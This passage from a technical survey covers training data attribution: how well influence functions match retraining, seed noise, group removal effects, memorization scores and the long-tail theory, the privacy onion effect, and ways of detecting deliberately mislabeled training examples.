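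Removing the example selected by the influence function moved the parameters about ten times as far as removing the one selected by RelatIF, and changed the training losses about eleven times as much. The outliers' high scores therefore reflect real effects in this model. But the loss on the test digit changed by similar amounts in both cases, and the difference of 0.0022 is smaller than either standard error. An outlier affects many predictions, and only a small part of its effect concerns any one digit. It is a poor explanation of a single classification because it would explain many others equally well.

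The figure for training losses may exaggerate the contrast if it includes the removed digit's own loss, which would rise more for an outlier than for a typical digit. The change in parameters does not have this problem. The experiment covers only top-ranked digits, so it does not show how closely removal effects follow gradient norms across the rest of the dataset.

### Do the estimates match retraining in deep networks?

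Logistic regression with a little regularization has a single best solution, so any change after retraining comes from the missing digit. Neural networks have many solutions of similar quality. If influence estimates still matched retraining in neural networks, the result from the digits would probably carry over.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, checked this in networks of increasing size. They removed one training example, briefly continued training from the trained parameters, and measured the change in a test image's loss. They then correlated the measured changes with the estimated ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that the training examples are in the same order by either measure, and 0 would mean no relation.

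For the MNIST test digit with the highest loss and its 40 most influential training digits, the rank correlation was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters, 0.51 in one with 44,000, and 0.22 in ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 reached 0.36. Training without weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) lowered the correlation from 0.97 to 0.51 in a tiny network that classified iris flowers.

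In the 2,600-parameter network, the influence estimates were good for the 100 training digits with the highest influence but much worse for 100 digits at the 30th percentile. The estimates were thus most reliable for the outliers in influence, perhaps because their effects were large enough to measure. This held only with weight decay, and even then the rank correlation ranged from 0.92 to 0.38 depending on the test digit.

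The agreement between estimated and measured effects did not hold at a larger scale. Basu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs, and took the 50 most influential photographs for each of two test images. They trained the model for two more epochs without each photograph in turn, and the correlations between the estimated and measured effects were below 0.15. But when they trained the original model for two more epochs on all the data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Changes like these can easily hide the effect of removing a single photograph, so the low correlations may be due to bad measurements as much as bad estimates.

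Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to its sources. For each of several networks, they deleted 20 random training examples one at a time and split the gap between estimate and retraining into five parts. Three of them accounted for most of it:

- **Starting point.** Retraining from the original untrained parameters can lead to a different solution than continuing from the trained ones.
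- **Damping.** The constant that practitioners add to the curvature keeps the estimated parameters close to the trained ones, while retraining has no such restraint.
- **Unfinished training.** Most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so retraining for longer changes them for reasons unrelated to the missing example, as it did on ImageNet.

The other two parts are errors in the ordinary sense, from treating the network's response as a straight line and from approximating H⁻¹g. Both were small. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions give a fairly accurate answer to a different question, which they formalized as the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the parameters that minimize

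(average change in predictions on the training data) − (loss on the removed example)/N + (λ/2) × (distance from the trained parameters)².

Here N is the number of training examples, λ is the damping, and the Bregman divergence measures the change in predictions. Because of the minus sign, the objective falls when the model fits the removed example less well, while the other two terms keep the model's predictions and weights close to their original values. Across five networks trained on MNIST, influence estimates had a rank correlation of −0.08 to 0.12 with full retraining and 0.52 to 0.99 with the PBRF.

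An influence function therefore roughly estimates how a trained network would change if it had to forget one example and otherwise stay the same. Bae and colleagues argue that this is enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. But it differs from the effect of removing the example and retraining, because a network that had never seen the example might have learned something else in its place. An outlier's high score can therefore be accurate for the PBRF but a poor estimate of what retraining would do.

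These near-zero correlations are weaker evidence about outliers than about ordinary examples, because twenty digits picked at random will mostly be typical ones, whose removal effects are tiny and hardest to measure. Basu and colleagues found that retraining from scratch and retraining from the trained parameters gave similar correlations, whereas Bae and colleagues found that the choice of starting point was a major source of mismatch. Different amounts of weight decay may explain some of this disagreement, since Bae and colleagues found that more weight decay shrinks the total mismatch.

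### How random seeds hide one example's effect

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. Suppose that removing a photograph raises a test loss by 0.01 on average, and that the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between one run with the photograph and one without it then has a standard deviation of 0.14, fourteen times the effect. To reduce that standard deviation to 0.005, half the effect, we would have to average 800 runs with the photograph and 800 without.

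Nguyen, Seo and Oh (*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, 2023) measured this noise directly. They used very small datasets so they could remove every training example in turn. One dataset had 150 training digits and 900 test digits, giving 135,000 training-test pairs. For each version of the dataset, they collected 50 models, five checkpoints from each of ten runs, and tested whether the removal changed the test loss by more than chance.

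With different starting parameters in each run, the average p-value was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for a set of 500 CIFAR-10 images. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05, and examples with no effect would average about 0.5. When only the order of the digits varied, the average fell to 0.025, so most of the noise came from the starting parameters. Bigger models were noisier even when only the order varied, with the average for the digits rising to 0.370 with a third layer and 0.786 with a vision transformer, a larger type of image model. Pairs that showed a clear effect across runs were rare, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for those.

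The scores also vary between runs. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) reports that five attribution methods were unstable and that leave-one-out retraining, the standard for judging them, was just as unstable. The paper proposes averaging scores over training runs, but a steadier score is not necessarily more accurate. In the digit experiment with different starting parameters, the cosine between gradients had an average p-value of 0.003, compared with 0.331 for retraining. Nguyen and colleagues call this overconfident. Over three seeds, scores from *f-INE* (2025), a method that treats influence as a hypothesis test, varied 64% less relative to their size than those from an existing method called LESS. This shows that the scores are consistent, but not that they agree with retraining.

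With enough runs, the effect of removing a single example becomes visible. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete and estimated removal effects by differentiating through the whole training run. The estimates had a correlation close to zero with results from individual retrained models, but it approached 0.9 when those results were averaged over hundreds of seeds. They conclude that leave-one-out retraining is noisy but not fundamentally flawed. Hundreds of runs per example are practical for a network this small but not for a large language model.

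Removing an example can also change how much the runs disagree, which even a precise average doesn't show. In an artificial regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one point whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but sharply increased the spread of predictions across runs. They also ranked random subsets of the concrete and digit data by their effects on the average and on the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings had 8% and 11% of their subsets in common, about what chance would produce. An outlier with no visible effect on the average could therefore still affect how much predictions vary between runs.

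When researchers can't do hundreds of runs, they can at least check which results hold across different seeds. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) did this in *Small edits, large models*, a study of Wikipedia. A volunteer group, the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, had added sourced material on animal welfare to 115 articles in 125 edits. The researchers fine-tuned a language model with about a billion parameters on 118 of these passages and 118 random Wikipedia passages. They then used MAGIC, a method that works backwards through a training run, to estimate how removing each passage would change the model's loss on 80 questions about animal welfare. They repeated everything with five seeds, each of which put the passages in a different order.

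In every run, the ten most influential passages all came from the volunteers. The order within the ten varied, so the researchers accepted a passage's high rank only if it recurred in at least three of the five runs. A passage about a restaurant group's slow progress on its promise to phase out battery-cage eggs made the top ten in four runs. Within each run, the estimates ranked the effects of removing five subsets of the passages in the correct order, but that check can't detect dependence on the seed because it uses the same seed throughout.

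The study also included a check for outliers, using 90 general questions about the same companies and people, such as how many stores a supermarket has. If the volunteers' passages had scored highly only because of something like long gradients, they should have dominated the top ten for these questions too. They filled only four to six of the ten places, as expected by chance.

The conclusion about the volunteers is less secure. The comparison passages were about unrelated subjects, so any text on animal welfare might have worked as well, and Brazilek and colleagues suggest testing this. They also disclose that they work with animal welfare research organizations. In a separate test, they fine-tuned one model on only the volunteers' passages and another on only the random passages. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. On the animal welfare text, it was 8.4 for the first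 model and 12.4 for the second, compared with 11.9 for the original model. The abstract calls this text held out, but the methods section describes testing both models on the same two sets of passages used for training, so some of the improvement may be memorization.

### What removing groups adds

Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of examples from large datasets, since a group's effect is easier to distinguish from noise. Removing a group can also reveal effects that no single removal would show. Suppose somebody adds a second copy of (10,10) to the five-point regression. Removing either copy changes the slope by only 0.012, because the other copy keeps the line almost where it was. Removing both changes it by 0.186, more than seven times the sum of the separate effects. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the same pattern in larger models, where related examples often influence a prediction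 together.

Effects can also cancel. In the original five points, the separate effects of removing the typing error, (1,4), and removing (10,10) add up to a rise of 0.148 in the slope. Removing both together lowers the slope by 0.026, because (10,10) has no effect once the typing error is gone.

Influence functions estimate a group's effect by adding up the estimates for its members, so they miss such interactions. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how much this matters for logistic regression. On each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. Some groups shared a feature, some had similar gradients, and some consisted of the most helpful or most harmful examples for a test case. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was between 0.89 and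 0.99, so the estimates were useful for ranking groups by effect. But they were usually too small, sometimes by a lot, which made them unreliable for predicting how much the model would change.

The same study estimated the influence of individual contributors to two datasets. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by paid workers, a worker's influence did not correlate with the number of examples they wrote. In a dataset about chemicals and diseases, labelled by simple programs, a program's influence correlated with the number of examples it labelled but not with its accuracy. Paying contributors per example would reflect their influence in the second dataset but not in the first.

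Removing a larger group from a neural network's training data makes the effect easier to measure but harder to estimate. Bae and colleagues found that as they removed more data, the error from the straight-line approximation rose sharply and the choice of starting point mattered more. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) studied how influence varies within groups. An estimated group effect near zero can mean that every member has little influence, or that strong influences cancel out. They removed random groups from the training data of a logistic regression and two neural networks, and found larger estimation errors for groups whose members' influences varied more. Clustering the members and adjusting each cluster's weight made the estimates more accurate. They measured accuracy against the PBRF, so the improvement may not carry over to full retraining.

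Removing a group does not show which members caused the change. If a group contains one outlier and 99 ordinary photographs, its effect could come entirely from the outlier or entirely from the rest. Retraining with only the outlier put back would help to separate them, but that again means measuring the effect of a single example. Removing a group made up only of outliers avoids this problem. Researchers then need to compare the result with that of removing a random group of the same size, because losing that much data could change the model whichever examples are removed.

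## Memorization measured across thousands of models

Measuring the removal effect of one example can take hundreds of training runs, too many to repeat for every example in a large dataset. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead used the same few thousand runs for all the examples. They were testing a theory about why neural networks learn the labels of unusual images, and even mislabelled ones, when doing so seems useless. If the theory is right, some outliers help a model with new data, and a learner can't learn those without also learning the useless ones.

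### Why a learner may have to memorize

Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that on many natural datasets a learner can't get close to the best possible accuracy on new data without memorizing labels, including those of outliers and mislabelled examples. Machine learning courses, by contrast, usually treat memorization as the opposite of generalization. Feldman models data as a mixture of subpopulations, a few common and many rare, which differ so much that a learner can handle one only after seeing an example of it. The data has a long tail if the rare subpopulations together make up a large share of it.

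Suppose a training set has 10,000 photographs drawn at random, each labelled "lobster" or "crab". On average, 90% of them show common kinds of lobster and crab. The other 10% show 1,000 rare kinds, such as blue lobsters, and each photograph has a 1 in 10,000 chance of showing any particular rare kind. About 368 of the rare kinds will appear exactly once in the training set, about another 368 won't appear at all, and the rest will appear more than once.

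Now suppose that 37 of the 368 lone photographs have the wrong label. A learner that ignores lone photographs has to guess between the two possible labels, so it gets about 184 of these kinds right. A learner that memorizes every label gets 331 right and 37 wrong. Each kind makes up 0.01% of future photographs, so memorizing raises accuracy by 147 × 0.01, or about 1.5 percentage points. Guessing on the 37 mislabeled kinds instead of memorizing them would add another 0.2 points, but the learner can't tell which labels are wrong because it has nothing to compare a lone photograph with. Memorizing every label raises accuracy as long as fewer than half of the lone labels are wrong. Pictures of things that never appear again make no difference to accuracy.

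Each memorized photograph adds only about 0.004 points to overall accuracy. Removing an example can therefore greatly change how the model performs on similar rare examples without noticeably changing its average performance.

In Feldman's results, how much memorizing helps depends on how common the subpopulations are and how large the dataset is. Not memorizing adds a lot of error when there are fewer examples than subpopulations. In one case with two labels, Feldman calculates that even the optimal algorithm is wrong on more than 25% of new examples. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization* (2025) examines a question theorists are still working on, which is when a problem itself requires memorization and when memorization comes only from the choice of learning algorithm.

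### Scoring every example with shared runs

The memorization score of a training example is

(chance that the model predicts its label correctly when the example is in the training set) − (the same chance when it is not).

If 95% of models trained on a cluttered photograph of a lobster classify it correctly, but only 20% of models trained without it do, the score is 0.75. This is a removal effect, but only on the model's prediction for that same photograph. Estimating it to within 0.1 by leaving out each of 50,000 examples in turn would take millions of runs. Feldman and Zhang's method needs far fewer:

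1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, each containing 70% of the examples.
2. Train a new model on each subset. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 for CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes.
3. For each training example, divide the models into those that trained on it and those that did not. For ImageNet this gives about 1,400 and 600 models.
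4. Subtract the share of correct predictions in the second group from the share in the first. The result is the memorization score.
5. To get the example's influence on a test image, keep the same two groups and compare how often they classify the test image correctly.

Every run provides information about every example. With groups of 1,400 and 600 models, the standard error of a score is at most about 0.024. Averaging over so many runs also reduces the noise from random seeds, which would otherwise hide the effect of removing a single example.

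The method measures the effect of removing an example from random subsets containing 70% of the data, rather than from the full dataset. This partly fixes leave-one-out retraining's problem with near-copies. If training on either of two near-identical photographs is enough for a model to get both right, each scores about 0.3 instead of 0, because the other is missing from 30% of the subsets.

Networks usually fit nearly all their training images, so the first probability in the score is close to 1. The score is then roughly the chance that a model not trained on the image gets it wrong. A mislabeled photograph will therefore score highly, so a high score doesn't show that memorizing the example helps with anything else. Feldman and Zhang needed test images to measure whether it does.

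### Removing the memorized images

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorization scores of 0.3 or more. Images with scores near 1 were a mix of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled examples, while those near 0 looked typical. When Feldman and Zhang retrained without the images scoring 0.3 or more, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing the same number of images at random lowered it by about 2.6 points.

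The gap of 0.8 points is fairly small. On ImageNet's 50,000 test images, it amounts to about 400 additional errors after removing roughly 400,000 training images, or one error per thousand images removed. About three quarters of the loss would have happened whichever images were removed. However, the high-scoring set includes mislabeled images, and removing those probably helps accuracy, which hides some of the value of the other images in the set.

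The random set also contains memorized images, at the same rate of 32%. If only memorized images mattered and their effects added up, removing a random set would lower accuracy by about 1.1 points instead of 2.6. Ordinary images must therefore matter too when many are removed together, even though the remaining images can make up for the loss of any single one.

These results concern a third of the dataset, which is far too many images to call outliers. They show that memorized images as a group are more useful than average, but not that the few hundred most extreme ones are. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) repeats the comparison on language tasks, using self-influence instead of the memorization score, and also finds that removing the highest-scoring examples hurts performance more than removing random ones.

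### Test images that depend on one training image

More specifically, the long-tail theory predicts that if a memorized image is the only training example of a rare kind, it should be the only training image that makes a large difference to accuracy on test images of that kind. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised the chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 0.15.

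| Dataset | Pairs | Different test images | Share of the test set | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |

MNIST has thousands of similar examples of each digit and almost no pairs, as the theory predicts. Chance can't explain the pairs in the other two datasets. The threshold of 0.15 is at least six standard errors. Also, when Feldman and Zhang ran the selection twice on CIFAR-100 with separate sets of 2,000 models, about 82% of the pairs in each run also appeared in the other.

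They then removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 of them, and retrained 100 times. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. The models trained on a random 70% of the data, and so without 15,000 images, averaged 72.3%. Removing about a thousand chosen images therefore lowered accuracy two thirds as much as removing 15,000 random ones. This is much stronger evidence than the 0.8-point gap on ImageNet.

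Near-duplicates could explain some of the lost accuracy. If a test photograph is almost a copy of a training photograph, a model can label it correctly by memorizing the training label, without learning anything about a rare kind of object. Feldman and Zhang found that pairs with an influence above 0.4 were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, of which CIFAR-100 has many. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed similar-looking objects from different sets of photographs. Near-duplicates are therefore a minority of the pairs, but they probably account for a disproportionate share of the lost accuracy because their influences are the largest. Repeating the removal on a version of CIFAR-100 without duplicates would show how much of the loss they explain.

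The pairs cover only a small part of the memorized training images. On ImageNet, fewer than one in 200 has a test image that visibly depends on it. One reason is that ImageNet has about 25 training images for every test image, so most rare kinds of image with only one training example would have no test example. Other memorized images are mislabelled or unlike anything else. The experiment usually can't show which explanation applies to a given image.

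### Cheaper substitutes for the score

Training thousands of models takes too much computation for most purposes, so researchers have looked for substitutes. Feldman and Zhang tried training a single network on all of CIFAR-100, then retraining only its last layer on each random subset. This was 720 times faster but found just 38 images with memorization scores of 0.25 or more, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The other layers had already learned to place the odd images close to others of the same class, so leaving an image out of the last layer's training did not remove its effect. Influence functions that cover only the last layer, a common way to save computation, may miss memorized examples for the same reason.

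Using loss as a substitute would take even less compute, since it needs only one trained model. Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026), in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*, trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 until it classified every training image correctly. They compared several measures with Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores. The logit margin is the gap between the model's two highest raw outputs, and entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities. The magnitude potential ratio, their own measure, compares how well an image's own class surrounds it with how well the whole dataset does, using the model's raw outputs as coordinates. The table shows the absolute values of the correlations.

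| Measure | Rank correlation with memorization | How many of the 500 most memorized images it put in its own top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.507 | 19 |
| Logit margin | 0.655 | 18 |
| Entropy | 0.661 | 19 |
| Magnitude potential ratio | 0.763 | 88 |

Random selection would find about five. Loss therefore sorts the dataset as a whole moderately well but misses nearly all of the most memorized images, which are the ones that matter here. The overlap may understate how well loss finds highly memorized images if thousands of images have scores close to 1, because tiny differences would then decide which of them make the top 500. The table also shows only the best of five settings that Torkamani and colleagues tried for their own measure.

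The experiments didn't test gradient norm. But in a network that has fitted all its training data, the gradients of memorized images have mostly shrunk along with their loss, so ranking images by gradient norm at the end of training is unlikely to identify the memorized ones well.

Measures that follow an image through training seem to work better. In their survey, Li and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.85 between how often a network classifies an image correctly during a single training run and the image's consistency score, which is close to one minus its memorization score. They also describe a gradient-based measure, the variance of an example's gradient across training. In *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025), Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues recorded the point in training after which a network always classified an image correctly. This point tended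 to come later for memorized images, but the correlation was only moderate.

Curvature is another candidate. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) describes a version that measures how sharply the loss bends when the input image changes slightly. Images with high curvature tend to look rare, mislabelled or ambiguous. For image-generating models, *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that average curvature on the training data tracks how often the model reproduces training images, which loss on held-out images does not reveal. This result is for the model as a whole, so it doesn't show whether curvature identifies the memorized images.

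Even a perfect substitute for the memorization score would have the same limits as the score. Do and colleagues show that data sellers can alter images to get high memorization scores without making them more useful, which is a problem for anyone who prices data by the score.

### Longer gradients with batch normalization

In *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, networks with batch normalization fit flipped labels faster and more completely than networks without it, but had larger gradient norms on those images after training. This seems to contradict the rule that memorized examples lose their gradients, since the networks that fit the labels better should have had smaller norms.

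The explanation appears to be the factor of the gradient that doesn't depend on the error. The study compares images with the same average loss over training and finds that the gradients of outliers are still longer with batch normalization. This suggests that the network's output on those images is more sensitive to its parameters.

Batch normalization takes an internal signal, subtracts its average over the batch, divides by its standard deviation σ and multiplies by a learned scale γ. The study analyses a simplified network with one such signal, at a point where the network already classifies everything in the batch correctly except one outlier. If the outlier's input has little in common with the others, a training step moves the network towards the outlier's label by about

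(γ/σ)² × (1 − (1 + t²)/B)²

times as much as it would without batch normalization. Here B is the batch size and t is how many standard deviations the outlier's signal lies from the average. With γ/σ = 2, a batch of 256 and an outlier at 5 standard deviations, the step is about 3.2 times as effective.

The ratio γ/σ also tends to grow during training. The outlier pushes γ up while the network gets it wrong, but in this example it contributes only about a tenth of the variance that determines σ. A higher γ then makes the network learn the outlier faster.

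To check that the longer gradients went with memorization, the researchers also trained models on random subsets, much as Feldman and Zhang did, and compared the predictions of models that had seen each flipped image with those of models that hadn't. The flipped images had larger effects in networks with batch normalization, so the type of network with longer gradients also memorizes more. The researchers don't report whether, within one network, the images with the longest gradients also have the largest effects. In one analysis they use gradient norm to measure influence, which assumes this connection instead of testing it.

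The choice of network affects how much is memorized. When 5% of the labels in CIFAR-10 were flipped, a vision transformer learned 99.9% of the flipped labels with layer normalization and 21% without it. An example that is a gradient-norm outlier in one network might therefore be unremarkable in another trained on the same data.

The researchers also added a penalty on γ/σ. With it, the network learned almost none of the flipped labels, down from nearly all, and still classified nearly all the other images correctly. Random wrong labels are the easiest case for such a penalty, because learning them never helps. Feldman's argument implies that a method that stops a network from memorizing wrong labels should also make it misclassify some rare but valid examples, so accuracy on those examples is the harder test.

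### Memorizing minority groups

Feldman and Zhang warn that limiting memorization will harm under-represented groups most. Other researchers have found that memorization can also harm these groups when a model relies on a misleading clue.

In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. A network can get most of its training images right by using the background, then memorize the exceptions individually. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, argue that this is especially bad for generalization, because memorizing the exceptions brings the training loss to zero, and training then stops pushing the network to learn about the birds. *FairDropout* (2025) likewise reports that networks generalize on majority groups and memorize minority ones. Its method directs the memorization into particular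 neurons during training and switches those neurons off afterwards, which reduced reliance on misleading clues.

The method comes from *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023). In that paper, switching off such neurons cut accuracy on memorized examples from 100% to 3% and narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. The narrower gap is only weak evidence that the memorization was useless, because the gap shrinks whenever training accuracy falls.

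Memorization can also help find the minority groups when nobody has labelled them. Fazla and Hashemi (2026) use an image's average loss over all of training as a substitute for its memorization score in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. They first train a network to rely on the background as much as possible by giving more weight to the images it already classifies easily. Images whose loss stays high are probably exceptions, such as waterbirds on land. They then train a second network to learn what the first one missed, and its losses show which birds are hard to recognize whatever the background.

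They used both scores to select 10% of Waterbirds and trained an ordinary network on that subset. Accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 81.2% when training on all the data, but average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%.

Fazla and Hashemi argue that single loss-based scores, such as GraNd and EL2N, mix the two kinds of difficulty. A common bird on an unusual background can score higher than an unusual bird on a common background. Selecting the 10% of images with the highest EL2N scores gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds. On MetaShift, another dataset with misleading clues, the same rule gave 35.2%, far below the 66.0% from random selection.

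These findings are consistent with the long-tail theory because the two concern different groups. Feldman's rare kinds have one example each, so there is no pattern to learn and memorizing is the best a learner can do. Waterbirds on land are a minority, but together with the waterbirds on water there are enough of them for a network to learn what a waterbird looks like, so memorizing each one is worse than learning that general pattern.

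### Removing outliers exposes new ones

In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tested what happens after memorized examples are deleted. They measured how easily an attacker could tell whether a given image was in a model's training set. Such attacks work best on images whose presence changes the model's output a lot, so their success is closely related to memorization.

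They trained 200,000 small models on random halves of CIFAR-10, ranked its 50,000 training images by how often the attack succeeded on them, and removed the 5,000 most exposed. These were generally atypical or mislabelled images, like those Feldman and Zhang found. They then trained new models on random halves of the remaining 45,000 images and repeated the attack.

The attack was set so strictly that it wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 images that were not in the training set. At that setting, it had originally identified 1.5% of the images that were. It had identified only 0.1% of the 45,000 less exposed images, so Carlini and colleagues expected a rate of about 0.1% after removing the more exposed ones. The rate was 0.6%, because images that had been safe had become exposed.

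They ruled out several simple explanations:

- **Noise.** Exposure scores from two separate sets of 100,000 models had a correlation of 0.9998, and 4,974 of the top 5,000 images were the same.
- **A smaller dataset.** Removing 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 least exposed, left the attack about as successful as before.
- **Spare capacity.** If the network had a limited amount of room for odd images, new ones should have filled it. Adding 5,000 randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100 did not protect the remaining images.
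- **Duplicates.** The effect persisted after they removed 5,275 duplicate images.

The effect was local. Carlini and colleagues took ten of the images that had become much more exposed and, for each, removed only the 25 training images that most reduced its exposure. This produced more than half of the increase in exposure seen when all 5,000 were removed. The same procedure had much less effect on randomly chosen images. Apparently, an odd image is less exposed when the dataset contains a few similar but even odder ones, and becomes one of the most exposed when they are removed.

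The two copies of (10,10) in the five-point regression behave similarly, since removing one makes the other far more important.

Adding data can also change which examples a model memorizes. Kozal and colleagues computed memorization scores for the images in the first ten classes of CIFAR-100, training networks on just those classes and then on 20, 50 and all 100. The same images scored higher when the dataset had more classes.

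An image's exposure is therefore very stable for a given dataset and training method, but it isn't a fixed property of the image. Someone who deletes the most exposed 10% of a dataset will find new outliers among the remaining images, and has to measure exposure again to identify them. So if a company deletes people's data at their request because it is exposed, it can expose other people's data. Removing the outliers lowered the models' overall accuracy by at most two percentage points.

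## Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

The exposed images that Carlini and colleagues deleted included both mislabelled and merely unusual ones, and nobody had a list of which were which. Researchers can get such a list by changing the labels of a known share of the training examples themselves. They then train a model, rank the examples by a score, and count how many of the changed ones appear near the top. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 lobster and crab photographs have flipped labels. Someone who checks 2,000 photographs in random order will find about 200 of the errors, while a perfect ranking would put all 1,000 first.

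This design is useful because the researchers know the right label for every example. Its weakness is that random flips are easier to detect than natural errors, as Seedat and colleagues also found. A random flip usually falls on a typical example, such as a lobster labelled "crab" that resembles hundreds of correctly labelled lobsters. People tend to mislabel photographs that are hard to tell apart, and those errors stand out less.

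### Influence functions and TracIn

Koh and Liang switched the labels of 10% of 4,147 emails between spam and ordinary mail, then trained a logistic regression on the full set. They then simulated a person who checks the emails in order of influence and corrects any flipped label. Over 40 repetitions with different flips, checking by influence repaired the dataset with fewer checks than checking by training loss or at random.

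The TracIn paper, *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, describes a harder test. The researchers trained a network on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, then gave 10% of the images the incorrect label to which this network assigned the highest probability, and trained again. Ranking the images by TracIn self-influence placed more than 80% of the wrong labels in the first 20% of the list, compared with fewer than 50% for influence functions and a third method. A reviewer who checked the first 20% of the TracIn ranking would look at 10,000 images and find over 4,000 wrong labels and almost 6,000 correct ones.

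All three methods used only the network's last layer in that test, which may have affected the comparison. TracIn also did best on MNIST with all the layers, but later results are closer. *f-INE* reports that TracIn and the paper's own method did about equally well on MNIST with 20% wrong labels, while influence functions were about 4% behind and TRAK about 14%.

### Memorized errors are harder to find

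Since memorizing a wrong label shrinks its gradient, gradient scores should get worse at finding wrong labels as training continues. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* measured this decline on a tenth of MNIST, with 20% of the digits relabelled at random. The researchers trained a network with 800,000 parameters for either 10 or 100 epochs, and ran the longer training with and without a penalty on large parameters, which makes memorizing harder. The table gives the average precision of each self-influence ranking, which is 100 if all the wrong labels come first and about 20 if the order is random.

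| Self-influence score | 10 epochs | 100 epochs, no penalty | 100 epochs, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, ten checkpoints | 98.7 | 72.1 | 99.0 |
| TracIn, last checkpoint | 94.0 | 39.9 | 97.9 |
| Influence function | 95.0 | 43.6 | 87.3 |

TracIn self-influence at a single checkpoint ranks examples by gradient norm alone. This ranking identified wrong labels very well in a network that had not overfitted, but poorly in one that had. Including earlier checkpoints recovered much of the lost precision. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) reports a similar failure on part of CIFAR-10, and explains that mislabelled images can have smaller gradients than correctly labelled ones, even when the gradients point in opposite directions.

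*Scaling Up Influence Functions* also compares scores with and without normalization, but only by inspecting the top-ranked digits, so it reports no detection rates. For a correctly labelled 5, the three most helpful training digits after normalization were 5s in similar handwriting. Without normalization, a 3 labelled "5" ranked fifth. Someone looking for label errors wants to see that 3, so normalization can hinder the search. Dividing both gradients in TracIn self-influence by their lengths leaves only their cosine, which is 1 for every example.

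Including curvature helped in some models but not in others. In samples of 4,096 sentences from a translation dataset, 256 had shuffled translations. The best average precision was 54 with curvature and 31 without it. For a large image model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, the best results were 64 with curvature and 62 without it.

### Low Shapley values

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, tested in three settings whether wrong labels really get low Shapley values:

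- a simple spam filter with 600 flipped labels among 3,000 emails
- a logistic regression with 100 wrong labels among 1,000 flower photographs
- a small neural network with 100 wrong labels among 1,000 pictures of shirts and T-shirts

In all three settings, the mislabelled examples were among those with the lowest Shapley values, so checking from the lowest value up found them early. Leave-one-out values worked reasonably well for the flowers but hardly better than random order in the other two settings. One likely reason is that Ghorbani and Zou measured performance on 1,000 separate examples. If performance means accuracy, it can only change in steps of 0.1 percentage points, and removing one email from 3,000 will often change no predictions. The Shapley value also counts the email's effect in much smaller training sets, where one wrong label matters more.

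Later researchers have proposed other ways of weighting the subsets. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) reports that its own weighting did best overall in a comparison on 13 datasets with 10% of labels flipped. Unlike self-influence, all of these methods need separate data with trustworthy labels to measure performance.

*Data Valuation for Medical Imaging Using Shapley Value* (2020) extends the test to naturally occurring label errors. The researchers computed Shapley values for a large set of chest X-rays, then checked the labels of the 100 images with the lowest values, the 100 with the highest, and 100 chosen at random. The lowest-valued group had many more wrong labels than either of the other groups. Some of the mislabelled images showed an enlarged heart or cloudy areas in both lungs.

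### Outlier Gradient Analysis

Chhabra and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, replace the influence formula with a search for outliers among the training gradients. They assume that most training examples help a trained model, so the few harmful ones should stand out. The method has four steps:

1. Train the model on all the data.
2. Compute the gradient of every training example at the final parameters.
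3. Run an outlier detector on the gradients and flag a chosen number of examples.
4. Remove those examples and train again.

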